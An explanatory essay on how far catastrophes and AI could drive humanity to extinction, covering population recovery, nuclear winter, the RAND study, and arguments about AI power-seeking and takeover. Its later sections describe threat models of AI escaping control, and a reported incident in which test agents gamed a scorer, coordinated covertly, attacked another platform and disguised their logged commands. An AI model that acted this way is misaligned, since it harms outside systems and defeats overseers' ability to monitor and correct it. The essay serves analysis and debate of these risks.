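Even 800,000 people could be in trouble if they lived in bands of ten that never met. These 80,000 bands would be about 40 km apart if spread evenly over the world's land. Rodriguez calculates that each would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another band. For groups of 100, it would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. People would also gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, and could signal with fires or salvaged radios.

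Her calculation ignores oceans and mountains and assumes that people want to meet. After an engineered plague, survivors might avoid strangers for years. She thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a whole generation, because the benefits of sharing work in a larger community would eventually seem worth the risk. Only a few groups would have to merge to form a viable one.

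### How long regrowth would take

A population that grows by a constant fraction *g* each year takes this long to reach eight billion from a starting number *N*:

years = ln(8,000,000,000 / *N*) / *g*

| Survivors | Growth of 2.2% a year | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 100 years | 230 years | 2,300 years |
| 80 million | 210 years | 460 years | 4,600 years |
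| 800,000 | 420 years | 920 years | 9,200 years |
| 1,000 | 720 years | 1,600 years | 16,000 years |

The number of survivors affects recovery time less than their growth rate does. At 1% annual growth, starting with 1,000 people instead of 800,000 adds about 670 years. Recovery from any starting number takes ten times as long if growth falls to 0.1%.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says the world's population grew fastest in the 1960s, at 2.2% a year, and associates 1% with farming societies and 0.1% with hunter-gatherers. The figure for farmers is optimistic as a long-run average, since the human population has grown by only about 0.07% a year since farming began, even with the industrial era included. Europe's recovery from the Black Death is a closer parallel. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarises William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*,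 the plague killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took two centuries to recover. That implies growth of 0.14% to 0.35% a year. At the higher rate, 800,000 people would need about 2,600 years to become eight billion.

But plague kept returning to medieval Europe, and good land was scarce for most of farming history. Survivors of a far deadlier catastrophe would have a nearly empty planet. Between 1790 and 1860, as farmers spread onto land taken from its inhabitants, the population of the United States grew by about 3% a year, partly through immigration. The survivors' population could also grow fast at first, then more slowly as the best land filled up.

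Growth would also slow long before the population reached eight billion, because farming without industry cannot feed that many people. Rodriguez cites an upper estimate of about three billion for mostly vegetarian populations with advanced traditional farming, and about 10 million for hunter-gatherers with very simple tools. Survivors would therefore need modern fertiliser and machinery to regain today's numbers, but not to spread back across the habitable Earth. At 1% annual growth, 800,000 people would take about 600 years to reach 300 million, roughly the world's population 2,000 years ago.

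### Nuclear winter as a test

Abrupt cooling would give people less time to prepare than any other environmental disaster. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that famine caused by smoke from burning cities could kill more than two billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Xia and colleagues used the 2010 world population of about 6.7 billion, so even the larger war would leave up to 1.7 billion people alive. That is twice as many as in Rodriguez's second case.

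Reisner and colleagues expect much less soot to form and spread, and therefore a milder winter. Their critics object that they modelled a fire advancing in a line, as most forest fires do, whereas the Hiroshima fire started in many places at once and burned more intensely. Reisner's team also left out secondary fires from causes such as broken gas pipes. Which team is right greatly affects how many people would starve, but it matters much less for extinction, because even in the more severe model the number of survivors is far above any estimate of the minimum viable population.

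The cold would also be uneven. In the models Rodriguez cites for a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5–10°C in the Southern. She expects farming to remain possible in New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa. Fishing could continue elsewhere because tropical seas would not freeze. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, compared island countries as refuges and rated Australia and New Zealand among the most likely to keep feeding themselves after a sudden loss of sunlight.

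New Zealand alone has about five million people, but it imports its petrol and diesel, and its farms depend on machinery made abroad. Refuges like this could also attract more migrants than they could feed. Farmers in the tropics would need crops that tolerate the cold, which mostly grow far away, so they might not be able to get the seeds if shipping stopped.

Fallout would add to the deaths but would not reach everyone. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would make about 30% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere lethally radioactive for adults. American and Russian arsenals now hold about a quarter of that explosive power, so Rodriguez scales the figure down to 7.5%. This method is rough because fallout also depends on the targets and the weather. Abandoned nuclear power stations might also melt down, but Australia has only one reactor.

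She names David Denkenberger, who directs a group that researches how to feed people after disasters, among the experts who do not expect humanity to fall below the minimum viable population. According to a correction in the comments, he does not expect extinction but does not consider the probability negligible. *Extinction of the human species* also considers it unlikely that nuclear war would kill everyone directly, but warns that it would severely weaken people's ability to respond to other threats.

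#### Cold that lifts and heat that stays

A nuclear or volcanic winter would probably end within about ten years. Survivors with enough stored food, fish and hardy crops might outlast it and then return to ordinary farming. Warming from carbon dioxide would last for many thousands of years, so no stockpile could outlast it.

However, warming builds up over decades or centuries, which gives people time to move and breed new crops while their industries still work. Permanent heat would therefore be most dangerous if something else had already destroyed civilisation. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez describes two such scenarios that MacAskill and John Halstead developed. In one, technology stagnates and people burn coal for so long that the warming causes civilisation to collapse. In the other, rival powers ignore the climate during an arms race and then fight a war, leaving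 the survivors on a very hot planet without the means to cool it.

At 17°C of warming, people might be able to live comfortably only in Antarctica. Rodriguez could not see how this would lead to extinction, but thought it could permanently stop technological progress, which would be an existential catastrophe. She found these scenarios more plausible than most of the other routes to disaster she had studied. Her interviewer was more sceptical because several unlikely things would have to happen together. Coal would have to stay competitive for many decades, with nobody managing to cool the planet artificially even after 5°C of warming. The history of climate policy gives little reason to trust governments to act early, but solar and wind power are already cheap enough to make another century of growing coal use unlikely.

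An unstable climate might be worse for farmers than a hot one. Farming began in several parts of the world only after the last ice age, when the climate became unusually steady. Some anthropologists think it was impossible before then because conditions changed too quickly. If survivors faced climate swings as large as those of the ice age, they might have to live by hunting, fishing and herding. Humans lived without farms for most of their history, so losing agriculture would threaten recovery more than survival.

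### Rebuilding industry

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, the 80 million survivors would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. A Happier World explains that they would still be far better off than people were then, because they would have tools, buildings and machines to copy, and a large share of humanity's written knowledge. MacAskill therefore thinks that even this loss would probably not destroy the ability to make industrial technology, and that people would regain it if they lost it.

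His main worry, which Kemp shares, is coal. The first industrial economies ran on it, and solar panels and modern wind turbines would be hard to make without existing industry. People have already mined much of the coal easiest to reach, and he thinks 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise without that coal.

Rodriguez is more optimistic. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she mentions a single surface mine, probably in Montana, with more coal than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution. Survivors in New Zealand could not easily use coal in Montana, but Australia also has large surface mines. Charcoal could replace some coal, as it does in Brazil, although making it takes a great deal of forest. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to restarting civilisation, discusses how society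 could recover without much coal or oil. A fuel shortage looks more likely to delay industry than to prevent it, at least after a first collapse. It would be a much more serious worry after several collapses, each followed by another century of mining.

Metals should be less of a problem. People have used up many rich ores, but the iron, copper and aluminium are now in buildings, cars and rubbish dumps, often in a purer form than in the ground. Rubber and phosphorus are harder to recover. Heating old rubber ruins the properties that make it useful, and phosphorus from fertiliser ends up scattered through soil and water. Crops would grow without extra phosphorus, as they did for most of history, but yields would be lower.

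#### Lost knowledge

Knowledge of how to run a power grid is divided among many workers and manuals, which makes it hard to lose completely but also hard to put back together. Rodriguez looked for skills that are both essential and very rare. She concluded that many chemists with doctorates would survive a 99% population loss, and that the danger of losing crucial skills altogether begins at around 99.99%.

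Small communities can also lose skills gradually. Most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, so a craft declines unless enough people learn it for a few to equal or surpass the teacher. Books would help, and may last for centuries in dry places, but they can rot within years in humid ones. Surviving examples do not always help people recover a technique. Roman concrete stood in plain view for more than a thousand years before builders made much use of anything similar.

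Japan is a more hopeful example. In the nineteenth century it sent observers abroad, brought foreign machines home to take apart, and industrialised within a few decades. But it had a strong government, a large population and foreign experts to learn from, and a few thousand farmers would have none of these. Unlike the first inventors, they would at least know that engines, vaccines and electric light are possible.

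#### How long rebuilding might take

*How long until recovery after collapse* divides the development of civilisation into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, from there to a complex pre-industrial society, and then to industry. How long recovery takes depends on how far people are set back and what they want to regain. Humanity took about 10,000 years to get from early farming to industry. Rodriguez thinks that survivors with tools and books to learn from would need a couple of thousand years at most.

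Natural hazards alone would probably leave survivors enough time to repopulate the Earth and rebuild. The human fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 87,000 a year. At that limit, the chance of extinction would be about 2% over 2,000 years and 11% over 10,000, and the true risk is probably much lower. The limit is based on a period when people lived in many parts of the world, so it would not apply to a few thousand survivors on one island.

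One of Rodriguez's readers fears that survivors would live by scavenging, which teaches few useful skills and encourages warlords to fight over a shrinking supply. He notes that after the Soviet Union fell, owners sometimes found it more profitable to sell a factory for scrap than to run it. Scavenging could plausibly hold back some regions for generations, but it would hold back humanity permanently only if every region still failed to rebuild long after everything worth scavenging was gone.

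### Second disasters

Rodriguez's estimates cover only the risk that a collapse leads directly to extinction. Several readers thought the indirect dangers, such as a later disaster or long stagnation, deserved more concern. People who quote her figures as the total risk after a collapse omit these dangers.

New weapons are one such danger. Rodriguez argues that people who can barely feed themselves could hardly launch a nuclear attack across the world. But a reader replied that as survivors recover, they might regain access to terrible weapons before they had rebuilt stable governments or treaties. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because some countries would keep their arsenals but lose the restraints on using them. The same reader doubted that fighting would stop once there was enough food, since many wars are about power or revenge.

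A recovered civilisation could also collapse again. If civilisation had a 90% chance of recovering each time, its chance of recovering from five collapses in a row would be 59%. Each cycle would use up more of the accessible coal and leave more carbon dioxide in the air. But people who remembered the last collapse might take more care to avoid another.

Haydn Belfield, who has written a chapter on collapse and recovery, considers both extinction after a collapse and a permanent failure to recover unlikely but possible. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he writes that it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. A brutal dictatorship might rebuild factories just as well as a democracy. If it then lasted indefinitely, humanity could lose most of the value of its future even after its population and technology had recovered.

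Future weapons could weaken the case for optimism more than any of this. One of the readers who thought Rodriguez too pessimistic about present-day disasters also argued that most of the extinction risk from war comes from arsenals that do not yet exist. He imagined a conflict with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered germs and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. These drones would be a common cause in the sense of the formula, and distance would protect people from them much less than it does from cold or hunger.

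## Whether an AI would have the means to kill everyone

Scattered survivors are safer from cold or hunger than from an attacker that searches for them. How much danger they would face from such an attacker depends on its capabilities. The most detailed study of these is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025, some months after RAND's assessment for the US government.

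The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to a species as adaptable, numerous and scattered as humans. One convincing scenario would refute this, but failing to find one would not prove it, since the team could only test scenarios it had thought of.

Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and that it asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The findings are therefore not probabilities and are not directly comparable with the forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Vermeer doubts that such forecasts are of much use to governments.

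### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The team examined three hazards that an AI might exploit, the first of which was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, lists three ways an AI could contribute to one: a government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to hit a scattered population directly or to contaminate all usable farmland.

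Vermeer adds that the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This is weak evidence that people would survive, because few land animals as heavy as an adult human survived that asteroid. The better reason to expect survivors is that people, unlike dinosaurs, can store food and move to milder places.

Engineered disease worried the team more. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more than the few thousand survivors Vermeer thinks could eventually repopulate the Earth. But the team judged that people or machines could probably design a pathogen that was close to 100% lethal, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so an AI would have to reach them in some other way. The team could not determine whether extinction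 by this route was likely, and did not rule it out.

The study mostly examines the hazards one at a time, though it acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine them. If a disease left one person in 10,000 alive and a second attack killed all but one in 1,000 of those, only 800 people would remain, possibly too few to last. That calculation assumes that the second attack finds the survivors as easily as anyone else. But they would probably be the most remote or best protected people on Earth, so a second attack would kill a smaller share of them.

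The third hazard was heat. The team concluded, in agreement with the climate models, that warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. However, much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and deliberately releasing enough of them could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis. It was less sure that AI would make much difference, since a determined enough group of people might attempt the same thing. Either the AI or the people would have to hide a very large industrial effort from international monitoring.

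### Accident and design

Someone trying to overheat the planet could get around the natural limits on warming from carbon dioxide, such as the finite supply of fossil fuel, by choosing another method. Similarly, a natural epidemic dies out when it runs short of people to infect, but an attacker could notice which communities had escaped and try again.

So a physical hazard that is survivable as an accident can be lethal when something brings it about on purpose. The climate models and the fossil record are good evidence about accidents but provide very little evidence about deliberate attempts.

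This alone does not make AI the greater threat, because an AI would also have to attempt it. People could attempt it too, and Vermeer points out that they do not need AI's help to destroy themselves. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, which would help protect against either kind of attacker. Machines might not need a habitable planet, whereas human attackers would unless they were willing to die.

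### What an AI would need

The team concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. If it lacked any of them, the attempt would fail. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

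#### The aim

The team thinks none of its scenarios could happen by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which analyses how safeguards could fail, stresses that an AI can do catastrophic harm without hostility. It might acquire resources or resist interruption because doing so helped with some other task. The two views can be reconciled: an AI could cause a global catastrophe by accident, but it is hard to see why it would then track down isolated communities by accident.

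One possible exception lies outside the three hazards that RAND studied. In a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluator METR, imagines a growing population of AI systems that runs its own mines, factories and power stations. She mentions that it might have to adapt to heat or pollution from its own industry. Machines could perhaps adapt to conditions that people could not, and human extinction would then be a by-product of that industry. This would require far more industry than exists today.

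A person could also give an AI the aim of killing everyone, and AI systems would be more help with this as they get better at carrying out long and complicated instructions. The RAND study does not examine whether an AI might adopt this aim without being told to.

#### Control of physical systems

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can affect the world without a body, contrary to a common objection, because language models can already operate software and people act on what the models write. But they also warn against equating intelligence with power, since a mediocre system that ran something important could do more damage than a brilliant one with narrow permissions.

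RAND's team thought an AI would need either human help or robots capable of general physical work to spread a disease. Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that published a reply to the study, objects that an AI could hire people, possibly with stolen money, or mislead them about the purpose of a job. A commenter who otherwise criticized the reply agreed that RAND had probably overestimated how much robots would need to improve.

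An AI might not have to seize control of physical systems. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the incentives to automate physical labour will be huge, because automation could make everyone much richer and give a country new military technology before its rivals. Companies and governments would then voluntarily hand factories and weapons over to AI, a few at a time. They have already begun to do this with software. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Sienicki and Sienicki, found that AI agents now carry out longer series of actions with less supervision, although those agents were still unreliable on complex tasks.

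#### Help and concealment

According to Axios, AI would have to get much better at hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things, before it could threaten everyone. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that developers had already observed a capacity for scheming and deception. Recent progress probably matters more for deception than for the other three requirements, because persuasion and concealment need no robots and improve with the models' general ability. An AI would still have to keep up the deception throughout its preparations, against investigators with AI tools of their own.

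The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes a similar point about defence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse the arguments about AI that guests had made on a popular podcast. LeCun argued that everyone will have a personal AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that it will block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. This defence is plausible if the assistants are independent of one another. If most were copies of a few models, a single flaw could disable many at once, or the attacker could be one of the models people relied on for protection.

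Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligent AI is practically impossible. Both men regarded extinction as unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but they disagreed about how quickly it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a long contest in which each new attack prompts a new defence, while Yampolskiy answers that people would have no second chance after extinction.

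#### Continuing without people

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power plants. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that killing all humans would therefore destroy the AI too. RAND's team likewise expected the infrastructure that AI depends on to shut down once enough people had died, perhaps while isolated communities were still alive. This dependence on people is currently the strongest reason to think that an AI could not kill everyone.

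Cotra's post describes what it would take to end this dependence. If every human died, the machines would have to repair their own power supply and buildings, and later mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make new chips. She wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this yet, but might be able to within five years and more likely than not would be able to within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will reach this point within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never will.

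Much of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which is improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind, especially their hands, which lack the sensors and fine control to pick things up without crushing them. He expects reliability to take longest. Six years after he wrote about a small delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, its maker had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere.

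A rough calculation suggests that poor reliability would delay a robot workforce by several years if production kept doubling. Suppose factories made 10,000 adequate humanoid robots in the first year and doubled their output every year. If no robot ever wore out, there would be a million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. If each one lasted only a week, there would not be 100 million working at once until about the twentieth year. The more serious problem for Cotra's forecast is that a robot that broke down every week would lose money, so nobody would keep doubling production.

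Lee's other doubt concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this kind of work because automating it is very profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The financial incentive is clear for chipmaking but weaker for the thousands of other jobs that support an industrial economy, such as repairing a cable in a crawl space or clearing a fault at a distant mine.

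Cotra also thinks a very intelligent AI might find a shortcut by inventing small, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials, making ordinary factories unnecessary. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some shortcut, but thinks it could take decades to develop. There is little evidence either way, because AI's recent advances in mathematics needed no laboratory and so don't show how quickly it could develop a physical technology.

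Cotra's milestone is stricter than RAND's requirement, however, because she asks when machines could keep growing indefinitely, while an AI would only have to outlast people to cause extinction. A modest number of chips running on solar panels, with a few robots to replace parts from abandoned stock, might last for years without a national grid or a chip factory. It is very doubtful that so small a force could find every survivor, but an AI could become able to finish off humanity some time before it was fully self-sufficient. The argument that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI also assumes that the AI would care about its own survival, and an AI acting for a human who wanted everyone dead, including himself, might not.

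### Time to respond, and no deadline

RAND's team was somewhat reassured that extinction would take a long time to bring about, which would give people time to notice and respond. Vermeer opposes halting AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits, and favours research on AI safety instead.

Slowness helps only if people recognise what is happening and can still stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why switching off a dangerous system might not be enough. Copies could be running in several countries, and other people or programs might already have acted on its output. Hospitals, banks or food distributors might depend on it so heavily that turning it off would cause another disaster. Organisations can avoid these problems by keeping backups and staff who can work without AI, but both cost money, and automation saves money partly by removing them.

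Existential Risk Observatory's more basic objection is that RAND tested the wrong thing, because conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any period, so the difficulty of killing everyone in a single campaign would hardly matter.

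One commenter objected that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had chosen to study methods of extinction, and losing control to an AI would not make a nuclear winter deadlier. The commenter argued that even a very clever machine has limited tools, so the Observatory should describe a strategy that would work. The reply was that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as happened in many genocides carried out with simple weapons, and that an AI in permanent control could take as long as necessary.

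The commenter is right that control does not change the physics of any weapon. But it does change who can organise a defence, and a community can't easily isolate itself from an authority that runs its food and power. The comparison with genocide is incomplete, because people who carry out a massacre expect to survive it. A ruler who relied on human killers would still need some other way to kill them. The occupation of the Netherlands lasted only five years, but foreign armies ended it, and after a worldwide takeover there would be none to help.

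What the Observatory's argument really depends on is permanence. Let *h* be the chance each year that an AI in control kills everyone, and *k* the chance each year that people regain control, whether through their own efforts or because the AI breaks down. If both chances are small and stay the same:

P(eventual extinction) = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

| Chance each year that the AI kills everyone | Chance each year that people regain control | Eventual chance of extinction |
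|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 91% |
| 0.1% | None | 100% |
| None | Any | None |

These figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. The Observatory takes *k* to be close to zero, which makes extinction nearly certain in the long run if *h* is above zero. If *h* is 0.1% and there is no prospect of regaining control, humans have an even chance of being extinct within 700 years. Someone who thinks an AI in control would never have a reason to kill everyone can accept everything the Observatory says about power and still expect no extinction.

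Nobody knows what *k* would be. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failing to recover by a certain date does not show that recovery is impossible, and that a claim of permanent loss needs separate evidence about what would keep people from ever regaining control. The Observatory offers little such evidence beyond assuming that a more intelligent ruler would not make a fatal mistake. But human governments have lost power largely because of rebellion, invasion, succession disputes or bankruptcy, and an AI that did not age and had no rivals might face few of these.

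As long as an AI needed human workers, it would have a reason to keep some people alive, and the workers would have some leverage over it. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work that robots can't. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before machines can manage alone. He thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, and hopes they would refuse. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. A strike by tens of millions could cripple the machines, and the workers' families would form a large population. A few thousand workers would be far easier to coerce, and to replace once the robots improved.

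## Whether an AI would do so, and whether it would leave survivors

An AI able to kill everyone might never have a reason to. Most researchers who worry about this risk argue that almost any aim would give a capable enough AI a reason to take control of the world, and that people would then die because the AI was using the planet for something else, not because it hated them.

### The argument for takeover

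The best-known version of the argument, which underlies Joseph Carlsmith's estimates, has six steps. The first four are that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that some of the dangerous ones will seek power over people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the last two steps, which are that this power-seeking will continue until humanity has lost all its power, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe.

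AI systems in full control would cause extinction only if they made the Earth unlivable or killed everyone for some other reason. Carlsmith did not have to argue that they would, because humanity's permanent loss of power already counts as an existential catastrophe. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that cares nothing about people would do so.

Incentives to rush the development of AI already exist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a belief, common in the United States, that the country is in a race with China to build AI that surpasses people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended trying to win it with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet seem determined to race, but they fear that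 American haste could start a race in which both sides would neglect safety.

One reason to expect AI systems to have unintended goals is the way developers make them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Developers reward the behaviour they want during training, but they do not write the system's goals and cannot reliably read them afterwards. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. Thorstad mentions a system that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. One that had learned to open chests with keys began to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

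The argument that unintended goals would lead an AI to seek power relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computers and allies help with almost any project, and an AI cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. An AI might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its final goal was.

### Would an AI want that much power?

Thorstad accepts that power would help with most goals, but he denies that we can infer from this how far an AI would go to get it. Money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if an AI cares so little about anything else that it would accept the permanent loss of human control to gain power.

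An AI with an unintended goal would not necessarily try to conquer the world. One that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be very unlikely to. Thorstad adds that many of the famous training failures involved very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent AI that gave everyone tumours after being told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

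The refusal is weak evidence. A system may answer a question correctly but act differently during a long task, and a system secretly seeking power would also have refused.

#### A theorem about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a firmer footing with a mathematical proof in 2021. They imagined an agent that moves between possible states of the world and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state *s* as:

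power(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from that state onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and E averages over the goals it might have. Turner and colleagues proved that, roughly speaking, a state that leaves more options open has more power under most ways of reassigning the rewards. A switched-off agent has no options left, so most assignments of reward favour staying on.

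A simplified example shows how the counting works and where Thorstad thinks it fails. Suppose an AI can end up in ten ways, one of which is shutdown, and each is equally likely to be the one it prefers. It will then prefer shutdown only one time in ten. Now add 90 outcomes in which the AI only counts sheep forever, which Thorstad calls "Dreamland". Nine times in ten, the AI will now prefer to count sheep, so by the same reasoning most AIs would do that and harm no one. A defender could reply that a clever AI would see these 90 outcomes as practically identical. But then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an AI will want, and counting them can't show that most AIs would resist shutdown either.

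Training does not assign goals at random. Thorstad points out that there are more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but his preference for helping is not a matter of luck. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an AI might reduce its options by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to deal with.

These objections are convincing against the claim that almost any goal leads to conquest. They do not show that AI systems will have safe goals, and Thorstad does not claim they do. Whether those goals are safe depends on what training produces in practice.

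### What AI systems have done

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but one set up a message board in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

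The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as correct answers. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the codes honestly, and most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. One agent directed hundreds of others. Some developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

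This is good evidence for two steps in Carlsmith's argument. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents were trying to get a passing score, and they sought allies, passwords and access to other people's computers because these would help. The agents were also built on language models, which Thorstad considers less likely to misread what people want. They seem to have understood what OpenAI wanted well enough, but they acted this way anyway.

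Other details support Thorstad. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, so they were not trying to survive at all costs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took part in the investigation and writes in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans (Greenblatt, 2026). One agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. The agents wanted a better score, and nothing in these findings suggests that any of them wanted to rule or harm people. However, a much more capable system might do far more damage for an equally trivial reason.

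The incident provides more evidence about containment. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, the end of the period METR examined. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar escapes, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

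METR's findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential information, though METR thought it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions. One critic wanted access like that of American air-crash investigators, with full editorial independence.

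The incidents should make people more confident that AI systems can acquire harmful aims that nobody intended and escape weak controls, but they don't yield a probability of extinction. The share of agents that joined an attack to pass a test doesn't measure the chance that an AI would try to take over the world. To estimate the risk of a takeover from that share, researchers would need to know how often real work presents such temptations, whether more capable systems would go further, and whether an attempt would succeed. The incidents also provide almost no evidence about whether a system in control of the world would kill everyone.

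### AI as an ordinary technology

Many critics doubt that any AI will be in that position. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology" that will spread through society gradually and remain under human control. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett’s Shortform*, expects that no single AI will become strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He thinks AI systems with unintended goals are more likely to join society and pursue those goals within it, much as people do.

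Rendall and his co-authors mention a practical reason to expect slower change. Even a brilliant idea has to be bought, produced and put into everyday use before it transforms an economy or an army. This delay would give governments time to learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft and medicines. The Hugging Face attack partly fits this view, since it was an alarming failure that people survived and investigated.

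But learning from accidents works only if people can recover from the worst one. Roman Yampolskiy thinks they could not. He compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to writing the most complex software in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. This standard seems too strict, since no aircraft is perfectly safe and several imperfect defences can together prevent most disasters. His comparison is more persuasive if the systems can change themselves and a single failure is irreversible.

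A world with many AI systems might be safer, because some could help people resist the others. A commenter on Soares's essay replied that European colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered much of the world. Another said AI systems might find it as hard to cooperate as people do. Some might also prefer to trade with humans, especially if people had capable AI tools of their own.

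Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic podcast arguments about existential risk and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs. The disagreements were mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about the facts of today's AI. If that is right, evidence could eventually settle much of the dispute, but some of that evidence might come from systems that one side does not want anyone to build.

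### How many people would survive

Soares argues that an AI that took control and was completely indifferent to people would kill them, because it would have other uses for what keeps them alive. It could burn forests, animals and people for energy, and if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars replaced them, and which survive largely because some people like them.

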